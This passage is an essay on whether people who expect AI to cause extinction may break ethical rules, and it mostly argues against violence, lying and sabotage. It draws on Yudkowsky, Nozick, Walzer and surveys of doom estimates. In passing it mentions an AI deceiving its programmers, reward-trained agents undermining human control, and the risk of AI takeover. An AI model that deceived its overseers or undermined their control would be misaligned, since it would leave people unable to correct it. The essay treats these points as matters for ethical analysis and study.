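Yudkowsky himself uses plain probability to explain why he worked hardest near 50%, where the curve is steepest, and eased off later. An hour of work that adds a hundredth of a bit raises the probability of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%, though it counts the same in bits. His distinction between the short and the long term may reconcile the two measures. A person can use probability to decide how much of their life to give to the problem, and bits to choose among projects from day to day. But the post doesn't draw that distinction, and a reader who took dignity as the whole goal would have no reason to ease off.

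*Success without dignity* also argues that effort is most valuable in the middle of the curve, but concludes that people should work hard now, because humanity "could really go lots of different ways" and isn't stuck at the bottom. The choice of measure matters less to someone who accepts that view. Near 50%, log-odds rise almost linearly with probability, so averaging probabilities or log-odds usually leads to the same choice.

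A person who is unsure where humanity stands on the curve has to choose between maximizing the probability of survival and maximizing the average gain in log-odds, because the two can rank projects differently. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of survival is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. Project A would add one bit of log-odds, but only in the 0.1% case. Project B would add half a bit, but only in the 50% case. Project B raises the overall probability of survival by about 0.86 percentage points, while Project A raises it by only 0.09. But Project A has the larger average gain in log-odds, at 0.9 bits compared with 0.05.

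Someone who maximizes the probability of survival will therefore tend to work on the hopeful possibility even while thinking it unlikely. That comes close to the habit Yudkowsky warns against, of acting only for the worlds in which one's plan could succeed, but this person still gives the hopeful possibility a 10% chance rather than assuming it is true. One unpersuaded commenter drew the same contrast between the two measures and suspected that log-odds were a way to justify working on alignment when success looked almost impossible.

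### "Why involve log-probabilities at all?"

Another commenter asked this, and whether Yudkowsky's rule would ever give different advice from "maxipok". Maxipok is philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In the discussion under *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reader who accepted much of Yudkowsky's reasoning also said he wasn't sure how much the log-odds were supposed to help.

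One reply described Yudkowsky's position as maxipok plus some claims about the world. On this view, the default chance of success is very low, and most plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance are fake, because their inventors assumed there had to be a plan. The reply gave the example of someone who thinks starting a third world war would create a 2% chance of solving alignment. The view also holds that although no available plan is enough by itself, some steps would make a surprising new plan more likely to work. For example, electing a president who understood the danger wouldn't solve the problem, but it would make a timely warning from scientists more likely to have an effect.

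None of these claims involves a logarithm. The same person also noted that a unit of measurement needn't be what someone is trying to maximize. People count their wealth in dollars without thinking each extra dollar is worth the same to them. This fits Yudkowsky's remark about playing for absolute probabilities in the long term. On that reading, the more dignified plan is the one with the higher overall chance of survival, so the gamble that raises that chance from 1% to 2.09% is the dignified choice. Anyone who refuses it has to show that its numbers are wrong, or give a reason to refuse it even if they are right.

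Very small probabilities are especially easy to misjudge. One commenter thought people should adopt schemes that break ethical rules if they offered, say, "+1e-5 odds of success", which is one chance in 100,000. Someone replied that most people misjudge such tiny gains, and are often wrong about whether the scheme helps or hurts. If the chance of survival is 0.1%, making everyone else's efforts 1% less likely to succeed would cancel the whole gain.

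## Why keep ethical rules when extinction is at stake?

The commenter who would break ethical rules for one chance in 100,000 of saving humanity may have misjudged the gain. But if he has checked it and the gain is real, a pessimist who still refuses to break the rules needs another reason. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that certain acts wrong their victims whatever they achieve. Yudkowsky keeps much the same rules because he thinks people are too bad at judging such schemes to act on their own conclusions, even after checking them.

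### Rights that hold whatever the outcome

Nozick set out his theory of side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains it with a case in which W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B, who is innocent. Three murders may be worse than one, but Nozick thinks A must not kill B, because A's duty not to murder is different from a duty to minimize murders.

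Nozick's reason is that people are separate from one another. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Nozick denies that this reasoning applies to a society, because no larger being loses a little when B dies and gains more when X, Y and Z live. B loses the only life he has, and other people benefit. To respect B as someone with his own life to lead, A must not sacrifice him to save the others.

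Applied to AI, this principle would forbid a pessimist from killing an innocent person to stop a company from killing everyone. The company's wrong would be far greater, but that would not justify the killing, however likely it was to work.

Nozick's constraint covers only unprovoked killing, so someone might argue that it no longer protects an executive who endangers everyone. But ordinary accounts of self-defense allow only force that is necessary and likely to end the threat. This argument therefore depends on whether an attack would work, which the constraint was supposed to make irrelevant.

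Nozick also allows some violations of a person's rights if the violator pays full compensation, though he is stricter elsewhere in the book. That might excuse a thief who can repay what he takes, but it couldn't excuse someone who switches on an unverified superintelligence, because if the system kills everyone, nobody will be left to compensate.

The encyclopedia's entry finds gaps in the argument. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, can hold that it is rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers it, without believing in a larger social being. And even if nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself for others, it doesn't follow that others may never impose the sacrifice on him. The entry calls Nozick's case for that further step suggestive but not compelling. Extinction adds another difficulty, because B will die anyway if nobody stops the AI. Killing him deprives him only of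 the time he had left before the AI killed him, though he still has no say in it.

The largest gap in Nozick's argument is that he left open, in a footnote, whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror." Human extinction is about as clear an example as anyone could give. So his argument gives a pessimist a firm reason not to kill one person to save three, but it doesn't settle whether they may kill one to save everybody.

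### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky gives his reasons in two essays. In one, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he describes revolutionaries who start out believing they are morally better than their corrupt rulers, then are corrupted by power too. He argues that they needn't have planned this, because they inherited the pattern from ancestors who left more descendants by following it. A person can therefore sincerely believe he should seize power for everyone's benefit when the belief mainly serves himself, and it will seem to him like an obvious fact. Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware.

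If he is right, a strong conviction that a crime would serve the greater good is poor evidence that it would. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people consider committing 10,000 crimes for the greater good and only one would really serve it. If they always recognize that one but also talk themselves into one in every hundred of the others, about 101 crimes will seem to serve the greater good, though only one would.

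The argument from bias settles most ordinary cases, because a 1% chance of being right is far too low to justify killing one person to save five. But a 1% chance of saving eight billion people is worth 80 million lives on average, so when extinction is at stake the argument holds only if mistaken crimes also do damage on a comparable scale. Suppose the one justified crime would raise humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points, and each mistaken crime would lower it by a tenth of a point by discrediting other people's work. With a 1% chance of being right, acting would then lower the chance of survival by about 0.08 points on average. If each mistake lowered it by only a hundredth of a point, acting would raise it slightly. Unlike Nozick's, Yudkowsky's refusal therefore depends on an estimate of how much harm bad schemes do.

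Yudkowsky states his rule as a paradox: for the good of the tribe, people should not murder even when murder would be good for the tribe. He deliberately leaves out "seems" because a person with the bias will answer that murder doesn't just seem good for the tribe but is.

Philosophers often test such rules with a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes an innocent person into its path. Yudkowsky imagines replying that the thought experiment requires the killer to know for certain that the push will save the five. A human with corrupted hardware can't know that, he would say, so the case can arise only for some other kind of mind. But he calls this reply "a dodge", because he thinks people can be forced into such choices. He points out that every legal system accepts some number of innocent prisoners in order to catch the guilty, even if nobody writes the number down.

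Yudkowsky also says that the rule is still "ultimately consequentialism", the view that consequences decide what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a family of such theories, called indirect consequentialism, which judge acts only by rules and judge the rules by their results. Because Yudkowsky's rule corrects a human defect, he would not impose it on a society of AIs that made accurate estimates. He adds that minds with the opposite bias, which overestimated the harm they did to others, would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

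One commenter on the 2022 dignity post suspected that people who bring up unintended consequences are often uncomfortable breaking popular rules and want an excuse not to. He wrote that it is easy to stop looking for further effects once you reach the conclusion you want. This is a fair point, because cowardice and fear of disapproval are biases too. In everyday life these biases do little harm, since little is lost by wrongly refusing to rob a bank. But if a scheme would prevent extinction, refusing it would let humanity die out. The case for always leaning toward refusal therefore has to rest on how rarely such schemes would work.

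### Why not just recalculate?

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the term "ethical injunction" for a rule that a person should keep even when he concludes that breaking it is right. He offers two possible justifications for such a rule, the bias already described and the danger of acts that usually go well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered.

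His example is self-deception. A belief in an afterlife may comfort someone for decades, then lead them to pray instead of seeing a doctor when they find a lump. Experience is a poor guide to such risks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an act gains one unit of benefit 95% of the time and loses 50 units the rest of the time. On average it loses about 1.5 units, but someone who has done it five times has a 77% chance of having seen only gains, in which case they will probably think the people who warned them were timid.

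A scheme that breaks an ethical rule may still look worthwhile after a person lowers his estimate to allow for bias and unforeseen disasters. Yudkowsky's main argument against going ahead is that the reasoning a person uses to correct a bias may be biased too. He gives the example of an unfinished AI whose programmers have made a mistake in its goals. If the AI concludes that it should deceive them, the mistake is the most likely explanation. Yudkowsky would want the AI to shut down automatically, without first considering whether shutting down is a good idea, because it would be using the faulty goals to decide.

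In a discussion of his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky added that an injunction is useful when the warning sign is much simpler to describe than the reasoning that led to it. A person may not be able to find the flaw in a forty-step argument for robbing a bank, but he can easily notice that its conclusion is to rob a bank.

A commenter in the same discussion objected that people often get around a rule by persuading themselves that it doesn't apply. He had heard shoplifters argue that a store had exploited its workers and so never rightfully owned the goods. A campaigner could similarly decide that an exaggerated claim about AI is really a simplification. The injunction then fails when the person most needs it, although a rule against plainly described acts, such as arson, is harder to evade this way than a rule against dishonesty.

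Yudkowsky says his "naive, idealistic" inhibitions protected him from serious mistakes he didn't know he was making. He also says that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules, while his own reflections have made him stricter than his parents were. He allows that a person can sometimes know better than the rules he learned, but thinks he should work that out before he is tempted to break them.

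This partly answers the objection that choosing an injunction is itself a calculation. It is, but a person can make it calmly and in advance, with evidence about how similar decisions have turned out for other people. He will be in a worse position to judge once a rival company is about to launch and he has thought of a plan. History offers little evidence about extinction, however, so the pessimist has to assume that schemes to prevent it go wrong in much the same ways as other schemes for the greater good.

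Yudkowsky suggested in the 2022 post that some people should stop making such calculations. Asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. Others count only the poor people helped. When someone mentions the other effects, they treat these as objections to consequentialism, although these are consequences too. Yudkowsky thinks the second group should go by their ordinary sense of good and bad behavior, because otherwise they will end up like a film villain whose grand plan the audience can see will fail.

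People outside AI later drew on his injunctions. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after misusing its customers' money. Its founder was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. One of the most upvoted posts on the movement's forum after the collapse called fraud in the movement's service unacceptable and linked to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

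### Lying to win support

Lying is the temptation Yudkowsky has discussed most concretely, because people kept recommending it to him. By 2008 some were urging him to lie about the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability, so that more people would support him. He thought they had no idea of the risks. A liar must protect a lie from every fact that might expose it, and eventually from the methods people use to discover facts.

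In the 2022 post, the imaginary reader proposes a gentler lie, telling people there is more hope than there is, which would keep them calm and bring in money that might be useful later. Yudkowsky answers that if good people were liars, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they couldn't coordinate with others or even among themselves.

Suppose that honest researchers warn of a catastrophe 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. A warning then multiplies a listener's odds of danger by nine, so someone who started at 10% moves to 50%. Now suppose that half of the researchers would give the warning either way, because they think fear helps the cause. A listener who can't tell the two groups apart should expect a warning 95% of the time if the danger is real and 55% of the time if it isn't. The same warning now moves the listener only from 10%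 to about 16%, so the honest researchers have lost most of their influence through no fault of their own.

Losing trust would matter most in the situations Yudkowsky hopes for, in which an unexpected opportunity appears and people have to recognize it and act together quickly. Someone who had spent years deceiving his supporters would first have to undo the deceptions, and they would have no reason to believe him when he tried.

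A campaign based on exaggeration might win the vote for an international treaty to halt superintelligence, then lose the treaty when the exaggeration came out. Lying does sometimes work in elections. When Yudkowsky asked in 2008 whether the politicians who lied more did better, a commenter replied that in recent American presidential campaigns they clearly had. The commenter conceded that such politicians generally don't go on to govern well, though he doubted that the lying was the main cause. But an election is over in a day, while a halt would have to last for years as hostile governments checked the evidence for it.

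Yudkowsky admits that honesty carries a risk. His imaginary reader asks whether it is wise to speak plainly when doing so may drive fools to desperate acts. He replies that he tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and it hadn't particularly worked. He also thinks that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked about the danger. The attack on Altman's home four years later suggests that the reader's worry was reasonable, and Yudkowsky had accepted the risk without claiming it was small.

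### Rules that a good forecaster should keep too

Unlike the corrupted hardware argument, blogger Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason for restraint that applies even to people whose judgment really is excellent. It discusses rules that people should not break even for good ends, starting with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. An assassin may be wrong about the results, but even a brilliant forecaster who foresees an orderly succession by someone better knows that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are. If everyone who felt sure were free to act, every leader would face constant attempts on his life. The only stable rule is that nobody acts on such foresight, including the few who are right.

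Yudkowsky makes a related argument about promises. MinibearRex's *SEQ RERUN Prices or Bindings?* summarizes another essay of October 2008, in which Yudkowsky asked whether ethical rules can be broken when the stakes are high enough or hold whatever the stakes. A hard case is a Catholic priest who could save humanity by revealing what he heard in confession. Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do. The penitent has already cooperated by confessing, because he expected the priest to keep silent. Yudkowsky doesn't find it obvious that the priest should now betray him.

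An engineer at an AI company might tell a safety researcher something alarming in confidence. If researchers broke confidences whenever they thought extinction was at stake, engineers would stop confiding in them. A pessimist thinks extinction is at stake in almost everything an AI company does, so for him an exception for extinction would leave little of the rule against breaking confidences.

Scott Alexander found it hard to say which rules deserve this treatment. He considered asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but that test would require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would be peaceful. A rule against being the first to break a working norm would let Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let a blogger mislead readers for a good cause, because many others already mislead theirs. He settled on roughly the rule that people shouldn't do what would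 be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has already failed so badly that keeping it means losing to opponents who don't. He admitted he couldn't say how much losing would justify an exception.

Scott Alexander was trying to settle a dispute among people who fear AI. Some work with the companies they consider least irresponsible, and others compare this to taking a job as a concentration camp guard because one would be slightly less brutal than the other guards. Some who work with the companies worry that mass campaigns against AI can attract violent people even when the organizers want none. Alexander concluded that neither side was breaking an ethical rule at the time, though he noticed that his test might also excuse the guard. Pessimists can therefore agree to keep ethical rules under pressure and still disagree about whether working at Anthropic breaks one.

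### When the stakes pass every threshold

Many philosophers think moral rules are strict but not absolute. In *Deontology*, Rawling describes a threshold constraint as a ban on certain kinds of act that holds only up to a certain point. Someone might think it wrong to kill an innocent person to save five others, or a hundred, but permissible to save a million. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that such thresholds are arbitrary additions, made to rescue deontology (the family of theories that treat some acts as wrong whatever their results) from devastating counterexamples. Another legal philosopher, Michael S. Moore, says in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that whether Alexander is right depends on the more basic question of how to understand deontology.

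A defender of a desperate gamble can ignore this dispute, because if there is a threshold anywhere, eight billion deaths must be past it. Someone who admits they would break a rule to save a million people seems to have no grounds for keeping it when everyone will die.

A well-known exception of this kind appears in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which argues that a state in a "supreme emergency" may set aside the usual rules of war, including the rule against attacking civilians. Howl at Pluto's *'Supreme emergency' revisited* (2013) traces the phrase to Winston Churchill's description of Britain's situation early in the Second World War. According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Walzer requires that the state be the victim of aggression, that it be about to lose, and that defeat be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of basic rights. Some just war theorists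 reject the exception because they hold that the protection of civilians is absolute, as Primoratz points out in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*.

A pessimist can easily argue that extinction would be worse than defeat in any war. Walzer's other conditions fit less well. AI companies are not attacking anybody in the ordinary sense, and whether disaster is close depends on a disputed forecast rather than on an army at the border. Walzer also wrote about states, which, unlike a lone saboteur, have some means of deliberating and answering for their actions.

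Jeremy Waldron raises another difficulty in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, where he considers whether the exception is neutral, meaning that a country's enemies could use it too. If AI risk counts as such an emergency, a saboteur can appeal to the exception, but so can a company's chief executive who thinks a more careless rival will kill everyone. He can use it to justify deploying an unverified superintelligence first, and the rival can do the same if he has the same opinion of the first company. The exception would then permit both of them to do what is most likely to cause the extinction it was meant to prevent.

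Acts excused by an emergency can also continue after it ends. Walzer thought the threat of a Nazi victory could excuse the British bombing of German cities only while Britain had no other way to fight back effectively. The bombing continued for years after that, and most of its civilian victims died in those years. Someone who accepts Walzer's exception can still expect people to overuse it.

These points don't answer the threshold objection, because its defender can stipulate a single act by a trustworthy person whom no one imitates. The better reply is that the size of a catastrophe alone doesn't permit a forbidden act. The act must also be an effective way to prevent the catastrophe, and there must be no decent alternative. One formulation of the supreme emergency exception lets a nation target civilians only if that is the best way to win. Bombing a city for no military benefit would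 be murder however desperate the war.

The commenter's one-in-100,000 chance of saving eight billion lives would save 80,000 lives on average. If the threshold is 10,000 and applies to the average number of lives saved, the commenter may break the rule. If it applies to what the act will actually achieve, he must follow the rule, because the act will almost certainly achieve nothing. Threshold deontologists need to say which they mean. The first reading hardly differs from ordinary consequentialism, since with stakes this large almost any scheme with a nonzero chance would pass. The second gives the pessimist a good reason to refuse long shots that harm innocent people, but no reason to refuse an act that would really work.

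### "The price point of failure"

Yudkowsky takes a position close to the second reading. When his imaginary reader keeps asking why it wouldn't be cleverer to lie, he allows that there might be an argument about violating one's ethics if doing so would save the world, but he sees no case for violating them and then dying anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. He also asks whether someone who would give up their ethics for enough in return should do it for so little.

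Yudkowsky thinks that a person who has lost hope gains nothing by breaking an ethical rule, and can still lose their ethics and a small remaining chance of survival. Defenders of desperate gambles usually argue that such a person has nothing to lose. Yudkowsky told a commenter who had proposed halting the supply of chips that people who throw away their ethics imagine they must be getting something in return, but actually damage the efforts that might still succeed.

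He also explained why he didn't expect to change his mind as the end approached. Desperate people, he knew, eventually come across a scheme that gets past their usual doubts. If he could already predict that the next such scheme would look convincing and fail, he reasoned, he should doubt it in advance. He therefore called himself a relatively safe person to be near while the world is ending. He conceded that someone unaware of the danger would be safer still, and that some of his admirers did not seem safe at all to his imaginary reader. He said he had failed to teach them what he knew.

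His refusal depends on the claim that no extreme and unethical act would save the world. He bases this mostly on a general sense of how such plans turn out and doesn't examine particular acts. The claim is plausible for violence against people or buildings, since other companies could carry on with the work. But it is empirical, so somebody who accepted the rest of his reasoning might someday find an exception.

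### The sinking of the *Hydro*

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* proposes that people should never murder an innocent person who has helped them, even if it is right, because they are much more likely to be mistaken about its being right. It then describes a possible exception, the Norwegian saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* in 1944. The ferry was carrying heavy water, which Germany needed for its attempt to build a nuclear reactor. Its watchman found Knut Haukelid and three companions after they had slipped aboard. Haukelid told him that they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to say nothing. Haukelid thought about warning him, decided that this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. The ferry sank in the deepest part of the lake. Eighteen people died, and 29 survived.

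Haukelid deceived a man who had helped him and left the man aboard a ship Haukelid was about to sink. Yudkowsky noted that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but still wrote that, in the end, "I can't say a word against it." He later added that he didn't know whether he could endorse rules that bind people in every possible situation, because the universe isn't kind enough for that.

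This doesn't make him inconsistent, since he never claimed to follow Nozick strictly, which would have required him to condemn the sinking or justify it as a way to prevent a catastrophic horror. But it does show what his rules allow. Haukelid knew where the heavy water was, had a reliable way to destroy it, and knew that Germany could not easily replace it. He also acted in wartime with London's approval, so he was not relying on his judgment alone. A desperate gamble by a pessimist usually has none of these advantages. Stealing money for safety research, for example, would not remove anything that AI developers need.

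The *Hydro* case is less comfortable given how little the saboteurs may have gained. If Germany was unlikely to build the bomb, 18 people died for a small reduction in a terrible risk. That is much closer to the commenter's arithmetic than to the demand that an unethical act should actually save the world. Yudkowsky could reply that the Allies didn't know how far behind the Germans were, and that the sabotage achieved its immediate purpose. Both are true, but a modern saboteur could also plead ignorance and point to a destroyed target. To condemn the modern saboteur while accepting the sinking of the *Hydro*, Yudkowsky needs to show that destroying the modern target would do little to prevent extinction, or that it would do more harm than good.

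One reader of the 2008 essays asked what would have followed if Haukelid had needed to promise not to harm the ship in order to get aboard. Yudkowsky's argument about the confessional suggests that the promise might have bound Haukelid even with a German bomb at stake, although he had accepted the deaths of the passengers. Yudkowsky's rule about promises protects people's ability to rely on one another's word, and a good enough result doesn't obviously override it. He tolerates the sinking because of its expected result. A pessimist who kept only the rule about promises could still commit sabotage, as long as he never promised not to.

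Yudkowsky therefore gives other people less assurance than Mowshowitz does. He asked readers of the 2022 post not to take it as a promise to "play nice". He said only that he mostly expected to, because he didn't think there would be any worthwhile alternative.

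## What if the estimate of doom is wrong?

Yudkowsky expects to keep his ethics because he thinks no drastic act would save the world. A pessimist who is less sure of his judgment has another reason for restraint, since his forecast of doom may be wrong. If it is, humanity already has a good chance of surviving, and a desperate act could ruin that chance. This reason is stronger the more likely the mistake is and the more damage the act would do.

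### How far informed estimates differ

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences. They estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

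Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the way the questions were asked exaggerated the danger.

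Estimates of doom also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% beforehand. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Professional forecasters disagree at least as much as researchers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg article about that work, describes the outlook for human survival as probably good but the odds of disaster as still worryingly high.

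Estimates of doom vary far less among AI systems than among people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10% (2026)* reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave answers clustered around 10% to the AI Impacts question. But those models were trained on much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

Prominent individuals' estimates also vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at above 80%, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20%, and LeCun at below 0.01%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

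Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly ruined its future by then. Any of these could be called his "p(doom)". He added that his numbers changed from day to day and deserved about half a significant figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set a much lower threshold, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030.

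Different definitions can't account for the whole gap between estimates of 99% and 1%. Yudkowsky and his critics also disagree about how AI will develop, and Christiano has explained his side in the most detail.

### Why Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overconfident

In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect extinction. Christiano replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, that governments might respond uselessly even if people agreed on the danger, and that no existing alignment plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. He objected mainly to how certain Yudkowsky was.

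Both men thought humanity had to succeed on the first attempt where failure would be fatal. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot before then, for instance by building small examples of alignment failures or studying how an AI might deceive its programmers before any AI could do so dangerously. He expected AI abilities to rise gradually, with training continuing throughout, so safety methods would not have to survive one huge jump. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research before it could overpower people. Success was still not guaranteed, because companies could build a dangerous system without solving the alignment problem.

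Christiano also thought MIRI's failures showed little about whether a larger field would succeed. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, he argued, and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established scientific fields solve routinely. He thought that when a technique didn't solve a problem immediately, Yudkowsky tended to conclude that research on it wouldn't help.

Christiano thought governments were unlikely to restrict powerful computers, but he gave this a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. If Christiano was right, and such a restriction would be enough to save humanity, then Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of survival was too low.

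Christiano acknowledged that he stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, and he has since become more worried about the speed of AI progress. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within anywhere from several months to several years. He wrote that within six months after that, AI could make more progress in algorithms than there has been in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also thought recent incidents had shown that training AI agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control.

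He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures are lower than the 46% he gave in 2023, but they cover a much shorter period and a narrower kind of disaster, so they aren't evidence that he became more hopeful. His example shows that someone can take a rapid intelligence explosion seriously and still be far less certain of doom than Yudkowsky.

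### Where the chance of survival lies

Suppose a pessimist has a gloomy model of AI, in which humanity has a 1% chance of survival. He is 80% confident in it. He gives the other 20% to a hopeful model, roughly of Christiano's kind, in which the chance of survival is 80%. His overall estimate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 80% = 16.8%

The hopeful model contributes 16 of those 16.8 points, so about 95% of humanity's chance of survival comes from the possibility that the pessimist is wrong, even though he thinks he is probably right.

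Suppose he can switch on an unverified superintelligence before anyone else does. If the gloomy model is right, the system has a 3% chance of behaving well, which triples the chance of survival. If the hopeful model is right, it has a 60% chance of behaving well, which is lower than the 80% chance of survival humanity would have had if researchers had taken the time to learn from their failures.

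| | Confidence in the model | Survival without the act | Survival with the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy model | 80% | 1% | 3% |
| Hopeful model | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Both together | | 16.8% | 14.4% |

The act lowers the chance of survival by 2.4 percentage points. It would still do so if the pessimist were 90% sure of the gloomy model. With confidence *c* in that model, the act gains 2 points with probability *c* and loses 20 points with probability 1 − *c*, so it pays only if

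2*c* > 20(1 − *c*)

which means that *c* must be above about 91%.

A pessimist can avoid wrecking the hopeful possibilities without knowing which part of his argument is mistaken. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people shouldn't pick one unlikely way for alignment to be easy and live as if it were true, since they would probably pick the wrong one, but this kind of caution doesn't require picking one.

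The possibility of error also weakens the excuse that the victim of a desperate act would have died anyway. If the hopeful model is right, the victim had an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence and might have lived for decades afterward.

A person's published doom estimate may already account for the chance that their model is wrong. The pessimist in the example should give 83.2% as his p(doom), even though his gloomy model gives 99%. Someone who still says 99% after allowing for error can give the hopeful model at most a 1.25% chance of being right, because a higher chance would by itself push survival above 1%. The 99.5% that Yudkowsky reportedly gave allows the hopeful model at most one chance in 160. The argument from error is therefore weakest for people with extreme final estimates, and Christiano's complaint was that the arguments for doom don't justify such confidence.

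### Acts that do little harm if the pessimist is wrong

A different act could bring the same gain as the superintelligence under the gloomy model but lower survival under the hopeful one by only one point, from 80% to 79%. The pessimist who is 80% confident in the gloomy model should take this gamble, because it raises the overall chance of survival from 16.8% to 18.2%. It would raise that chance for anyone more than one-third confident in the gloomy model.

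In general, if the act gains *a* points under the gloomy model and costs *b* points under the hopeful one, it pays when confidence in the gloomy model is above

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose an act gains two points if the pessimist's estimate is right. To break even, the pessimist must be 50% confident in the estimate if the act loses two points when the estimate is wrong, 71% if it loses five, and 83% if it loses ten. A pessimist who is 80% confident can accept a loss of up to eight points.

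The argument therefore applies only to acts that would do substantial damage in a safer world. It is a strong argument against switching on an untested superintelligence, which would risk everything that could be gained if the hopeful model is right. It may be a weak argument against a theft that nobody discovers and that pays for useful research. A pessimist who refuses to steal needs an ethical rule against it, or evidence that thefts meant to fund research are usually discovered and damage other people's work.

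The source of hope matters as well as its size. If the hope rests on alignment being easy, an unverified system might behave well 75% of the time, and rushing would lower the chance of a good outcome by only five points. If it rests on companies noticing failures and slowing down, or on governments acting in time, rushing could remove most of it. Christiano's reasons for hope in 2022 were largely of the second kind, since they involved learning from trial and error, which takes time.

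### When one person supplies every number

So far the example has treated the gain of two points as known. In practice, the person who thinks humanity is doomed usually also estimates the scheme's chance of working. If his judgment is poor, both numbers may be wrong.

Suppose he starts 95% confident in the gloomy model. Switching on the superintelligence then has an expected gain of 1.9 points and an expected loss of one, so it looks worthwhile. If he learns that many well-informed people disagree with him and lowers his confidence to 92%, the net gain falls to 0.24 points. But if their disagreement also makes him doubt his judgment of the scheme, and he halves its expected gain under the gloomy model, the result is a net loss of 0.68 points. The disagreement reverses the decision by lowering both his confidence in the model and the gain he expects if the model is right.

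In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky warns that people who recalculate may repeat the original error. The warning applies here because the pessimist chose the 92%, the halved gain and the 20-point loss himself. Outside reviewers would help, especially those who don't share his view of AI.

However, the errors may not all favor the gamble. Yudkowsky expects both alignment and clever schemes to fail because of unforeseen problems. If he overestimates how common such problems are, he may be too pessimistic about both. Some schemes he rejects would then be more likely to work than he thinks, but humanity would also need them less.

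### Yudkowsky expects bad surprises

The central example assumes that being wrong would be good news, but Yudkowsky mostly expects surprises to be bad. He said in the 2022 post that people who reason well would already have accounted for this, so his near-zero estimate of survival was meant to include it.

His view can be put into the same arithmetic. Suppose the pessimist remains 80% confident in the gloomy model, but thinks that if it is wrong, the truth is usually worse. He gives 19% to a grim model with a 0.1% chance of survival and only 1% to the hopeful model. His overall estimate is now

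0.8 × 1% + 0.19 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 80% = 1.62%

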